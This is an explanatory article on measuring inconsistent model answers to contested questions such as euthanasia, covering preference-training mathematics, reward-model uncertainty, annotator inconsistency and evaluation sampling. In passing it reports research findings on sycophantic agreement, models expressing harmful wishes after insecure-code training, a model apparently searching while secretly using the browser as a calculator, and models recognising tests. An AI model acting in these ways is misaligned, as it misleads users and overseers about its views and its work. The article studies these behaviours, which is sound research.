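# Inconsistent answers from language models on questions without a settled answer, and how to measure them

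## What counts as brittle behaviour

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by choosing one small piece after another. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. Because the program usually chooses with some randomness, the same question can get a different answer each time, and rewording the question can change the probabilities themselves. Often only the phrasing of the answer varies, but sometimes an assistant recommends a policy in one reply and argues against it in the next. Behaviour is brittle when the substance of an answer changes in this way because of something that should not affect it.

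Brittleness is fairly easy to recognise on a question with a ground truth, meaning an answer that anyone can check, whatever their preferences. It is harder to recognise on a contested question, where informed people disagree and there is no ground truth. The table below gives an invented example with one question of each kind. An evaluator asks three models each question in the same three wordings, ten times per wording, starting a fresh conversation each time, and sorts the replies on euthanasia by stance as support, neutral or oppose.

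| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should euthanasia be legal? | 10 neutral | 6 support, 4 oppose | 10 support |
| Should the law permit euthanasia? | 9 neutral, 1 support | 6 support, 4 oppose | 10 oppose |
| Ought euthanasia to be lawful? | 10 neutral | 6 support, 4 oppose | 10 support |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 10 Canberra | 6 Canberra, 4 Sydney | 10 Canberra |
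| Which city is Australia's capital? | 10 Canberra | 6 Canberra, 4 Sydney | 10 Sydney |
| Name the capital city of Australia. | 10 Canberra | 6 Canberra, 4 Sydney | 10 Canberra |

Model A is stable apart from one stray reply. Model B gives mixed replies to every wording. Model C gives the same answer each time it sees a given wording, but its answer reverses between wordings. On the Australia question, an evaluator can mark Sydney as wrong. The euthanasia question has no answer key, so the only evidence of a fault is disagreement among the replies. A model that supported legalisation in all thirty replies, or opposed it in all thirty, would be at least as stable as Model A.

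The factual rows exaggerate a real effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks and put them to 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. The models often got a question right in at least one wording, which suggests that they had the knowledge and that the wording determined whether they retrieved it. It is less obvious that a model has a settled answer about euthanasia to retrieve, and whether it does depends on what its training contained.

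### How an assistant is made

Developers begin with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. In the course slides *Lecture 1*, Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida and the senators of Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. A base model's training text includes arguments for and against euthanasia, and its training rewards it for predicting what people write, whichever side they take, so it can continue a text in either direction.

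Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to answer questions by imitating example responses. It also learns something about handling contested questions if some of the examples deal with them, for instance by setting out both sides.

The next stage is preference optimisation, in which a person or another model sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's example is a pair of one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue, one that names the scattering of light and one that trails off into "it's basically just physics". Records of these choices are called preference data. Developers either fit a reward model to the data and train the assistant to maximise the scores it gives, or train the assistant directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation (the next section gives the mathematics). Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers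 use preferences when there is no right answer, whereas fine-tuning on examples and training on checkable tasks both assume some notion of "correct".

Many recent recipes end with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model tries a problem, the program tests the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. These tasks don't teach a model about subjects like euthanasia, but in practice this stage can also include prompts whose answers a program can't check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published one such pipeline, with its data, in *Olmo 3*. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the final stage used about 105,000 prompts. Programs compared mathematical answers with reference solutions, ran test cases on code and checked whether responses obeyed the constraints in a prompt. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, for which a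 judge model, a language model that scores another model's responses, gave a mark between 0 and 1. For open-ended chat, the judge had no reference answer. One of the three chat sources, WildChat, is a collection of conversations between users and chatbots that includes political debates. It supplied some 7,000 prompts, about 7% of the total, and only a fraction of those can have concerned contested questions.

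The preference stage is therefore the natural place to look for the origin of a model's stance, though not the only one. The evidence on which stage changes a model's judgements is mixed and indirect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages. It reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, more than doubled after the preference stage, and that the increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

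In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and found an earlier turning point for this judgement. In the two models with checkpoints (saved copies) from each training stage, the answers changed during supervised fine-tuning. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook material but reversed them on chat messages. The result carries over only loosely to euthanasia, which, unlike authorship, has no right answer. Still, it shows that a small set of examples can set the direction of a judgement before any preference data is used.

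Developers also use written principles to train models. Anthropic reported using a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it intends the model to have, at various stages of training. Claude also uses the document to create synthetic training data. A written principle may therefore have influenced a model's answer to a contested question even if no annotator ever saw that question. Anyone who attributes brittle answers to too little preference data has to account for these other sources of guidance.

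### Missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and contested questions

Answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to preferences. Sometimes the question is clear and has one correct answer, but the model lacks the knowledge to give it. Sometimes the question is ambiguous because it leaves out something the answer depends on ("Who won the final?"). Sometimes the question is clear and the facts are available, but people still disagree because they weigh the considerations differently.

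Each case calls for a different reply. The default behaviours in OpenAI's first Model Spec, a public set of rules for how its models should behave, included expressing uncertainty, asking clarifying questions when necessary and assuming an objective point of view. These match the three cases fairly well. A model that lacks knowledge should admit it or look the answer up. When a question is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user means or state its assumption. Stating the assumption is an option in the later list of rules that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

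OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that call for balance on contested questions. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the Model Spec's aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Anthropic set a similar goal for Claude in a post on political even-handedness, which Fortune (2025) summarised as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. These are company policies, and a user who asks for a recommendation might reasonably prefer a committed view with reasons. Either kind of answer could be good, but answering at random, as Model B does, is hard to defend.

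Evaluators often merge the cases because many tests look only at whether repeated answers agree. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single correct answer, one with several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one with a crucial detail removed. They tested how well 16 measures of uncertainty sorted good replies from bad, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. The measure that relies on agreement among repeated answers scored 0.51 on the single-answer questions. It scored only 0.39 when several answers were valid, because correct replies differed from one another. It scored 0.36 when ambiguous questions were mixed with the single-answer ones, because the models picked one reading, almost never asked for clarification, and then repeated themselves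 with apparent confidence.

None of the five models in that comparison was a reasoning model, so newer systems may do better. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Models could often recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but they rarely asked for clarification when answering. The Claude models asked most often, but still on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

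The same problem arises with contested questions, which Goloburda and colleagues did not study. "Should euthanasia be legal?" is somewhat ambiguous, since one reader thinks of a doctor giving a lethal injection at a patient's request and another of withdrawing treatment. A model that gives thirty identical replies might always read the word the same way without having a fixed view of the practice. If the replies are mixed, the model might still answer consistently once told which practice the user meant.

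An evaluator can test whether a model's answers vary because information is missing by supplying that information. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a clarification reduced a model's uncertainty most on questions classed as ambiguous and least on those classed as knowledge gaps. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty that documents would resolve, uncertainty that clarification would resolve, and a lack of ability that neither would fix. On a question about euthanasia, the evaluator can define the practice, state the relevant facts and ask again. If the answers still vary, missing information is a much less likely explanation.

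### Spread, shift and changes that are not brittle

Models B and C fail in different ways. Model B shows only within-prompt spread, which is variation among answers sampled repeatedly from the same prompt. Model C shows only between-wording shift, which is a change in the distribution of answers when the same question is worded differently.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers a simple measure of spread. It puts each question to a model five times under identical conditions and takes the share of runs that give the most frequent answer:

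$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of runs giving the most frequent answer}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

With five runs, the value ranges from 0.2, when all five answers differ, to 1, when all agree. For the ten runs in the invented table, the formula gives Model B 0.6 and Model C 1 on every wording of the euthanasia question. An evaluator who repeated only one wording would find no inconsistency in Model C.

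An evaluator can just as easily mistake random variation for a shift caused by wording. Suppose the evaluator asks Model B each wording once. Any two of its answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so nearly half of all comparisons between wordings would look like a shift, even though the wording has no effect. Measuring a shift therefore requires asking each wording more than once, with the prompt repeated exactly. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) keeps even the answer instruction and the order of the options fixed when it repeats a prompt. The spread of answers can also depend on wording. In that paper, the share of split results rose from 2.5% under plain questions to 4.0% under negative ones of the "Don't you think…?" type.

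*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured both spread and shift in three frontier models deciding clinical cases in which values conflict. On an identical retest, 3% of decisions departed from a model's usual choice. When the experimenters rephrased the value-laden parts of a case, the figure stayed below 9%, which they could not distinguish statistically from the retest. As a control, they reversed the ethical content, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B. Departures then rose sharply, as they should, because a model that gave the same decision for both patients would be ignoring what the patient wanted.

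Current models may not be brittle everywhere. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five recent model families gave the same moral verdict on 90 to 100% of reworded pairs. But it used only ten pairs, and the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way.

In the reversed cases, a change of answer is justified because the question has really changed. Small edits can also change a question. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, treat two phrasings of whether euthanasia is morally acceptable as equivalent, but point out that someone might oppose it morally and not legally. On their measure of disagreement among answers to related questions, which has a maximum of about 0.46, the chat version of Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Some of the disagreement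 on euthanasia may be brittleness, and some may reflect a legitimate distinction between morality and law. Their human participants were inconsistent about euthanasia too.

Desirable variety is separate from brittleness. Many different responses can satisfy an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a poem about a goldfish or for the name of a desert animal, and a model that always named the camel would be rather dull. Answers to contested questions can also differ in their examples, order and tone without any fault. The definition of brittleness concerns substance, which for a question like euthanasia mostly means the stance. Whether even a change of stance is always a fault is disputed, as a later section discusses.

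### Who needs the measurement

Someone who asks an assistant for advice usually sees one reply. If the assistant behaves like Model B, four in ten users get the case against legalisation and six in ten get the case for it, and none of them can tell that other users got the opposite case. This could affect what people believe. Moore and colleagues cite 2023 work by Krügel and colleagues, which found that inconsistent advice from language models can affect users' moral judgement.

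Developers need to know whether a model's behaviour is brittle because they now publish descriptions of the character they are trying to produce. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. Developers can compare a model with such a description only if its behaviour is steady enough. If a model is even-handed when a question is worded one way and partisan when it is worded another, a developer who tests only one wording will learn very little about the model's character.

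Researchers who report a model's "values" run the same risk. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, in English, Spanish and French. With the official wording, changing the language moved GPT-3.5 by 2.125 points on the economic axis. With paraphrased items, the shift was almost zero (−0.031). Differences between languages persisted in the results as a whole, and answers to individual items correlated strongly between the official and paraphrased versions, at 0.79 or higher for every combination of model and language. Even so, reporting the 2.125-point shift as an effect of language would have been misleading, because it depended largely on how the items were phrased.

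## Why thin preference data could leave answers unsettled

Preference data could leave a model's answer to a contested question unsettled in two ways. Developers may have collected few comparisons that bear on the question. Or the annotators who compared responses may have split almost evenly, so that even thousands of comparisons favour one side only slightly. Under the standard mathematics of preference optimisation, these two situations lead to different results, and in some cases thin data would do no harm.

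### From comparisons to probabilities

Suppose annotators see two replies to "Should euthanasia be legal?", reply *a* in favour and reply *b* against, and choose the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert describes as the backbone of reward modelling. It gives each reply a score *r* and assumes that the probability of choosing *a* depends only on the gap between the scores:

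$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose one over the other. If 55% choose the supportive reply, the gap is ln(55/45) = 0.20. If 95% choose it, the gap is ln(95/5) = 2.94. A single score means nothing by itself because, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out, adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

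The formula also doesn't account for how strongly annotators feel. A 55/45 split gives a gap of 0.20 whether the annotators held firm opposing views or could barely choose between the replies. Some annotation forms let annotators rate how much better one reply is, but according to Lambert, almost all developers reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

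$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the assistant gives reply *y*. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the assistant's replies, and it grows as the assistant departs from the reference model. The number β sets the price of departing. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total, which means that r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives

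$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds that the reference model gave to *a* over *b* by e raised to the power (r_a − r_b)/β.

With β = 0.5, that factor is the square of the annotators' odds. If the reference model is equally likely to give either reply, a 55/45 split moves it to 60% support and a 95/5 split moves it to 99.7%. The table adds two other starting points, which could belong to two wordings of the same question.

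| Annotators' split | Reward gap | Support after training, from 30% | From 50% | From 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 39% | 60% | 78% |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| 95/5 | 2.94 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Training almost eliminates the difference between the wordings when annotators nearly agree, but when they split 55/45, the model still mostly opposes legalisation under one wording and mostly supports it under the other. A base model may well respond to wording in this way, and training on evenly split comparisons does little to correct it.

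Direct preference optimisation leads to the same place without a separate reward model. As Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, explain, the formula can be read backwards: any change from one model to another implies a reward, here β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)$$

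and the developer adjusts the assistant directly until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices.

Training usually stops short of the ideal solution, which probably keeps a model's answers to contested questions even closer to what they were before training. In experiments with Pythia and Llama 3.2 models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised the reward faster when the scores of a model's responses varied more. For two equally likely responses, the variance is about 200 times smaller when their scores differ by 0.20 than when they differ by 2.94.

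Both replies in the table take a side, though, and people who disagree about euthanasia may still agree about what an assistant should say. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a balanced reply to either partisan one. Then a reference model that gives balanced replies only 10% of the time, and splits the rest evenly between support and opposition, ends up giving them about 98% of the time. This is Model A from the invented table in the previous section, and annotators don't have to agree about euthanasia to produce it. Answers to a contested question stay unsettled only if annotators also disagree about how an assistant should handle it, or if the data lacks comparisons that show their preference.

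### When the sign is an accident

So far the annotators' split has been a known quantity. Developers have to estimate it from a sample, and with *n* comparisons and a true share *p*, the standard error of the estimated gap (its typical sampling error) is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

For a 55/45 split and 20 comparisons, the standard error is 0.45, more than twice the gap. About a quarter of such samples would show a majority for the wrong reply, and another 16% would show a tie. With 2,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.045, and only a few samples in a million would show the wrong majority. A 55/45 gap needs about 400 comparisons to be two standard errors from zero, while a 95/5 gap needs roughly ten, so a dataset large enough for most questions can still be far too small for the contested ones.

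A wrong sign does more damage when β is small. If one developer's 20 comparisons split 12 to 8 in favour of the supportive reply and another's split 8 to 12, the estimated gaps are 0.41 and −0.41. With β = 0.5 and a starting model that supports legalisation half the time, the first developer's model supports it in 69% of replies and the second's in 31%. With β = 0.1, the figures are 98% and 2%, so either model would seem to have a firm position, even though the two datasets differ in only four choices.

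Something similar could happen between wordings within one model. If the reward model errs slightly towards support on "Should euthanasia be legal?" and slightly towards opposition on "Should the law permit euthanasia?", a low β amplifies both errors and produces the behaviour of Model C, which always takes the same stance on each wording but opposite stances on the two. With a high β, the model behaves more like Model B. Lowering β can also remove a reversal, however. If the reward gap is 0.20 towards support on both wordings, lowering β to 0.1 raises support from starting points of 30% and 70% to 76% and 95%, so support becomes the most frequent stance on both.

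These calculations make the large simplification that each wording has its own separate set of comparisons. A real reward model is a language model adapted to produce a score, and it generalises. Comparisons about assisted suicide or the refusal of treatment will affect its scores for replies about euthanasia, so 20 comparisons on the exact question may understate the guidance available. It also represents two paraphrases in similar ways, so its errors on them should usually point in the same direction, whereas Model C requires them to differ. Generalisation can also make the scores less accurate if the reward model has learned to score longer or more confident replies higher and one reply happens to be longer or more confident.

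Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. That check can miss the problem because the comparisons come from one set of responses, and developers then use the model to score the different responses that the assistant learns to write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model can be highly accurate on held-back comparisons and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

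### Underspecified reward models

Machine-learning researchers knew of this problem well before it came up for assistants. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-back data of the same kind. The data gives no basis for choosing between these models, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training examples.

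D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar kind of failure, in which a model learns a misleading pattern from its training data. One skin-cancer classifier, for instance, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Two classifiers trained in the same way should share that kind of fault, whereas underspecification should make them differ. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk. If thin preference data leaves a model's stance to chance, then assistants trained in the same way with different seeds should disagree more on contested questions than on others.

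Eisenstein and colleagues looked for the same thing in reward models. At each model size, they trained five language models from scratch with different seeds. For each task, they then made five reward models from each language model, again changing only the seed. At the largest size (3 billion parameters), the 25 reward models for summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons and the 25 for helpful replies averaged 69.2%, with standard deviations below one percentage point. Despite these similar accuracies, when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

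Some of the 16 responses may have been almost equally good, and two judges choosing at random would disagree 94% of the time, so the disagreement is less serious than it sounds. The reinforcement learning result is more telling. As the summarising model trained against one reward model, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank its outputs, especially when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was small. This would be expected if optimisation pushes a model towards responses about which the comparisons provide little information. However, the tasks were summarising and helpful dialogue, so the experiment doesn't show that a different seed would change a model's stance on euthanasia.

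In Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be harmless, because adding a constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt doesn't affect training. The danger is clearer in their simulation, where a policy chooses among three options with noisy reward estimates and the worst option has the noisiest estimate. Over 1,000 draws, optimising the estimates had a 39% chance of leaving the policy worse than choosing at random. Accounting for the noise as well cut that chance to 0.15%.

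Their remedy amounts to multiplying β by the variance of the estimated reward, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model is highest where the reward is least certain. On a contested question with few comparisons, the assistant would stay close to the reference model. That keeps it from taking an arbitrary firm stance, as Model C does, but if the reference model gives mixed answers, the assistant will keep giving them, as Model B does.

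The base model also affects the outcome through the reward model, because developers build that from a language model too. Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models to score every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", and those built on Meta's Llama to words about individual achievement and freedom.

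The researchers trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical comparisons to test whether more preference data would remove the difference between them. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, reducing the difference took around 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

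This is good evidence for one part of the hypothesis, that modest amounts of general preference data leave traces of the base model. But those traces can be stable. The contrast between Gemma and Llama held up across 54 variations of the prompt. If a base model leans the same way under every wording, it will still lean that way consistently after training on thin preference data. Answers will be brittle only if the base model's answers already vary with wording or the reward model's errors do.

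### Annotators without a prior preference

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no preference for the comparisons to measure, although everything above assumes they do. It draws on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Some respondents had no opinion but answered anyway, which researchers call a non-attitude. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different phrasing produces a different preference.

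Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets where people score material from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person (20%) received scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, 240 of 673 such pairs (36%) did. The typical annotator contradicted themselves on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The 20% and 56% for PRISM are hard to reconcile unless annotators with many pairs were much more consistent than the rest, so the pooled 20% is the safer guide to the dataset as a whole.

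They then examined 44 of the PRISM contradictions with identical prompts and replies. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". Another 14 looked like constructed preferences. One annotator scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, one person rated the harmfulness of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Overall, 17% of ratings on equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

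Sorting the 44 cases relied on judgement, and the non-attitudes included every case of generic content, where nobody would expect firm values. Constructed preferences matter more on contested questions, but the sample contains only a few such preferences. Both datasets use scores, whereas most preference training uses comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete replies can be easier. Boredom among the annotators could also explain the contradictions, but Ghafouri and colleagues answer that these persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with phrasing and content.

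If contradictions were only random noise, more annotators would help. For example, if 95% of people with a real preference favour reply *a*, but half of all annotators choose at random, the observed split is 72.5/27.5 and the gap shrinks from 2.94 to 0.97. The gap still has the right sign, and a larger sample makes the estimate of it more precise. If nobody has a preference, the true gap is 0, and a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 0. The assistant then favours neither reply more than the reference model did.

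Constructed preferences are harder to deal with. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the supportive reply when the question says "legal", but only 40% choose it when the question says "the law permit". With 2,000 comparisons for each wording, the estimated gaps would be about 0.41 and −0.41, each about nine standard errors from zero. The developer would have plenty of data, but training on it would make the assistant reverse its stance when the wording changes. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would make Model C harder to dislodge.

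Some evidence suggests that the errors don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A better statistical model, with separate terms for annotators and items, might absorb such patterns, but it would need repeated and reworded items to estimate them, and most preference datasets have few. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model, and nobody yet knows how much of this instability reaches an assistant's replies.

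### A range of characters

The explanations so far describe training as acting on individual replies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from researchers at Anthropic, proposes that training acts on a whole character. In this account, a base model has to learn to imitate many kinds of writers and characters in order to predict human text. Later training refines one of these characters, called the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished model behaves.

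In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, the base model begins with a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and every training example counts as evidence. Characters who would have given the trained response gain weight and the others lose it:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{training}) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(\text{training responses} \mid \text{character})$$

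Like the formula for the trained assistant, this one multiplies a starting distribution by a factor from training. But because the weights apply to characters, evidence from one subject carries over to others.

In an invented example, a model is equally likely to answer as either of two characters, a careful adviser who sets out both sides and an opinionated friend who supports legal euthanasia. Training includes ten balanced answers about gun control. If the adviser would give such an answer 90% of the time and the friend 50%, each example multiplies the odds in the adviser's favour by 1.8, and all ten raise them to about 357 to 1. The model will now give balanced answers on euthanasia, even though no training example mentioned it. If the ten examples were instead about coding, and both characters would answer them alike, the odds would stay even and the answers on euthanasia would stay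 mixed. On this account, the amount of preference data on a question matters less than whether the training as a whole has ruled out the characters who would answer it differently.

Several experiments show training spreading in this way. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying, for example, that there were 38 American states. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests expressed a wish to harm people, but this effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona account explains the difference, since writing insecure code on request isn't evidence of a malicious character. On this account, an accidental pattern in the training examples could also affect answers on a subject the developer never considered.

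On this account, answers to prompts unlike anything in training should be consistent where the remaining characters agree and mixed where they differ. The prompt also counts as evidence about which character is speaking. A question worded like a statute might make a lawyerly character more likely, while the same question worded like a campaign leaflet might favour an activist. *The persona selection model* states that the Assistant need not be one coherent character across contexts. *The Assistant Axis* offers some support for this. It identifies a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how far a model is operating as its usual Assistant. Movement along that direction predicts lapses into harmful or bizarre behaviour, though these are much more dramatic than a change of stance on euthanasia.

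Marks and colleagues also report mixed results when text falls outside the chat format used in training. Given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a programming file, much as a base model might. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip that would decide which of two tasks the model would do. It gave 88% probability to the result that led to a harmless dice problem and 1% to the one that led to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Over 50 such prompts, the post-trained model generally favoured the task it preferred elsewhere, while the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. Post-training can evidently settle behaviour well beyond the cases it covers, but not reliably.

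The weakness of this account is that it can explain almost any result. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, replied that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Few human characters would do this. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model combined conflicting evidence about the Assistant badly. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and they consider the strictest version of the account, in which fine-tuning is just this kind of updating on evidence, somewhat too strong for the data. The odds of 357 to 1 come from that strict version.

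Still, the accounts have different implications for how a developer should steady a model's answers on euthanasia. If comparisons are merely scarce, collecting more of them should help. If annotators construct their preferences from the wording, more comparisons could make the answers less steady. And if training selects a character, training on balanced answers about gun control might steady the answers on euthanasia without any new data on that topic.

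## Choosing the questions

If thin preference data makes a model brittle, it should do so only on some questions, so a test's result depends heavily on which questions it includes. An evaluator can draw a representative sample of the prompts people send, which gives an estimate of how often brittleness occurs, or search for prompts that make the model fail. A search can find failures and the prompts that trigger them, including failures too rare to turn up in a sample, but it can't show how often users run into them.

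### Sampling ordinary use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well ordinary and selected prompts forecast a new model's misbehaviour after release. They took conversations with a model already in use, cut each one off after a user's message, had the newer model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in these replies. For comparison, they used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the ordinary conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts from the challenging prompts got it right in 7 of 13, about the same as chance.

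For GPT-5.4, forecasts from the ordinary sample were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They also underestimated one behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, predicting about a twentieth of its eventual rate. None of the behaviours was a change of stance on a contested question, so the study supports sampling as a method but does not estimate brittleness.

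Most evaluators have no access to a company's conversations, but WildChat is public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. For the three newest models, the estimated rates of misaligned behaviour were on average within roughly a factor of three of the real rates. Errors were much larger for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which rarely appear in conversations from 2023 and 2024. This is less of a problem for evaluators who want to ask single questions, such as ones about euthanasia.

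Real conversations also look less like a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real or simulated conversations. Many of the conventional tests were coding or exam problems, so it isn't clear how the model would class a question like "Should euthanasia be legal?" asked on its own. A long list of such questions, though, looks somewhat like a questionnaire.

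A sample also has to be large enough to contain the failure. If a failure occurs on a share *p* of prompts, the probability that it appears at least once among *n* prompts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A failure that affects 3 in 100,000 prompts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 100,000 prompts. More generally, an evaluator who tests *n* prompts can expect to see any failure more common than about 3/*n*, so a set of 300 questions could easily miss one that affects fewer than 1% of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. With 1,000 prompts, it forecasts how likely the worst prompt in 100,000 is to produce the behaviour, although the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of evaluation set.

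Contested questions can be scarce in a sample too. Suppose they make up 2% of prompts. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20, so the evaluator might deliberately include more, then weight each group *g* by its share *W* of ordinary use:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_g W_g \times \text{rate}_g$$

If contested questions make up 2% of all questions, and the model is brittle on 20% of them and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%. A test set in which half the questions were contested would give 10.5% unless the results were reweighted. Williams and colleagues suggest a correction of this sort for rare failures. It requires knowing how likely each prompt was to enter the test set, which an evaluator usually doesn't know for prompts found by a search.

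### Establishing that a question is contested

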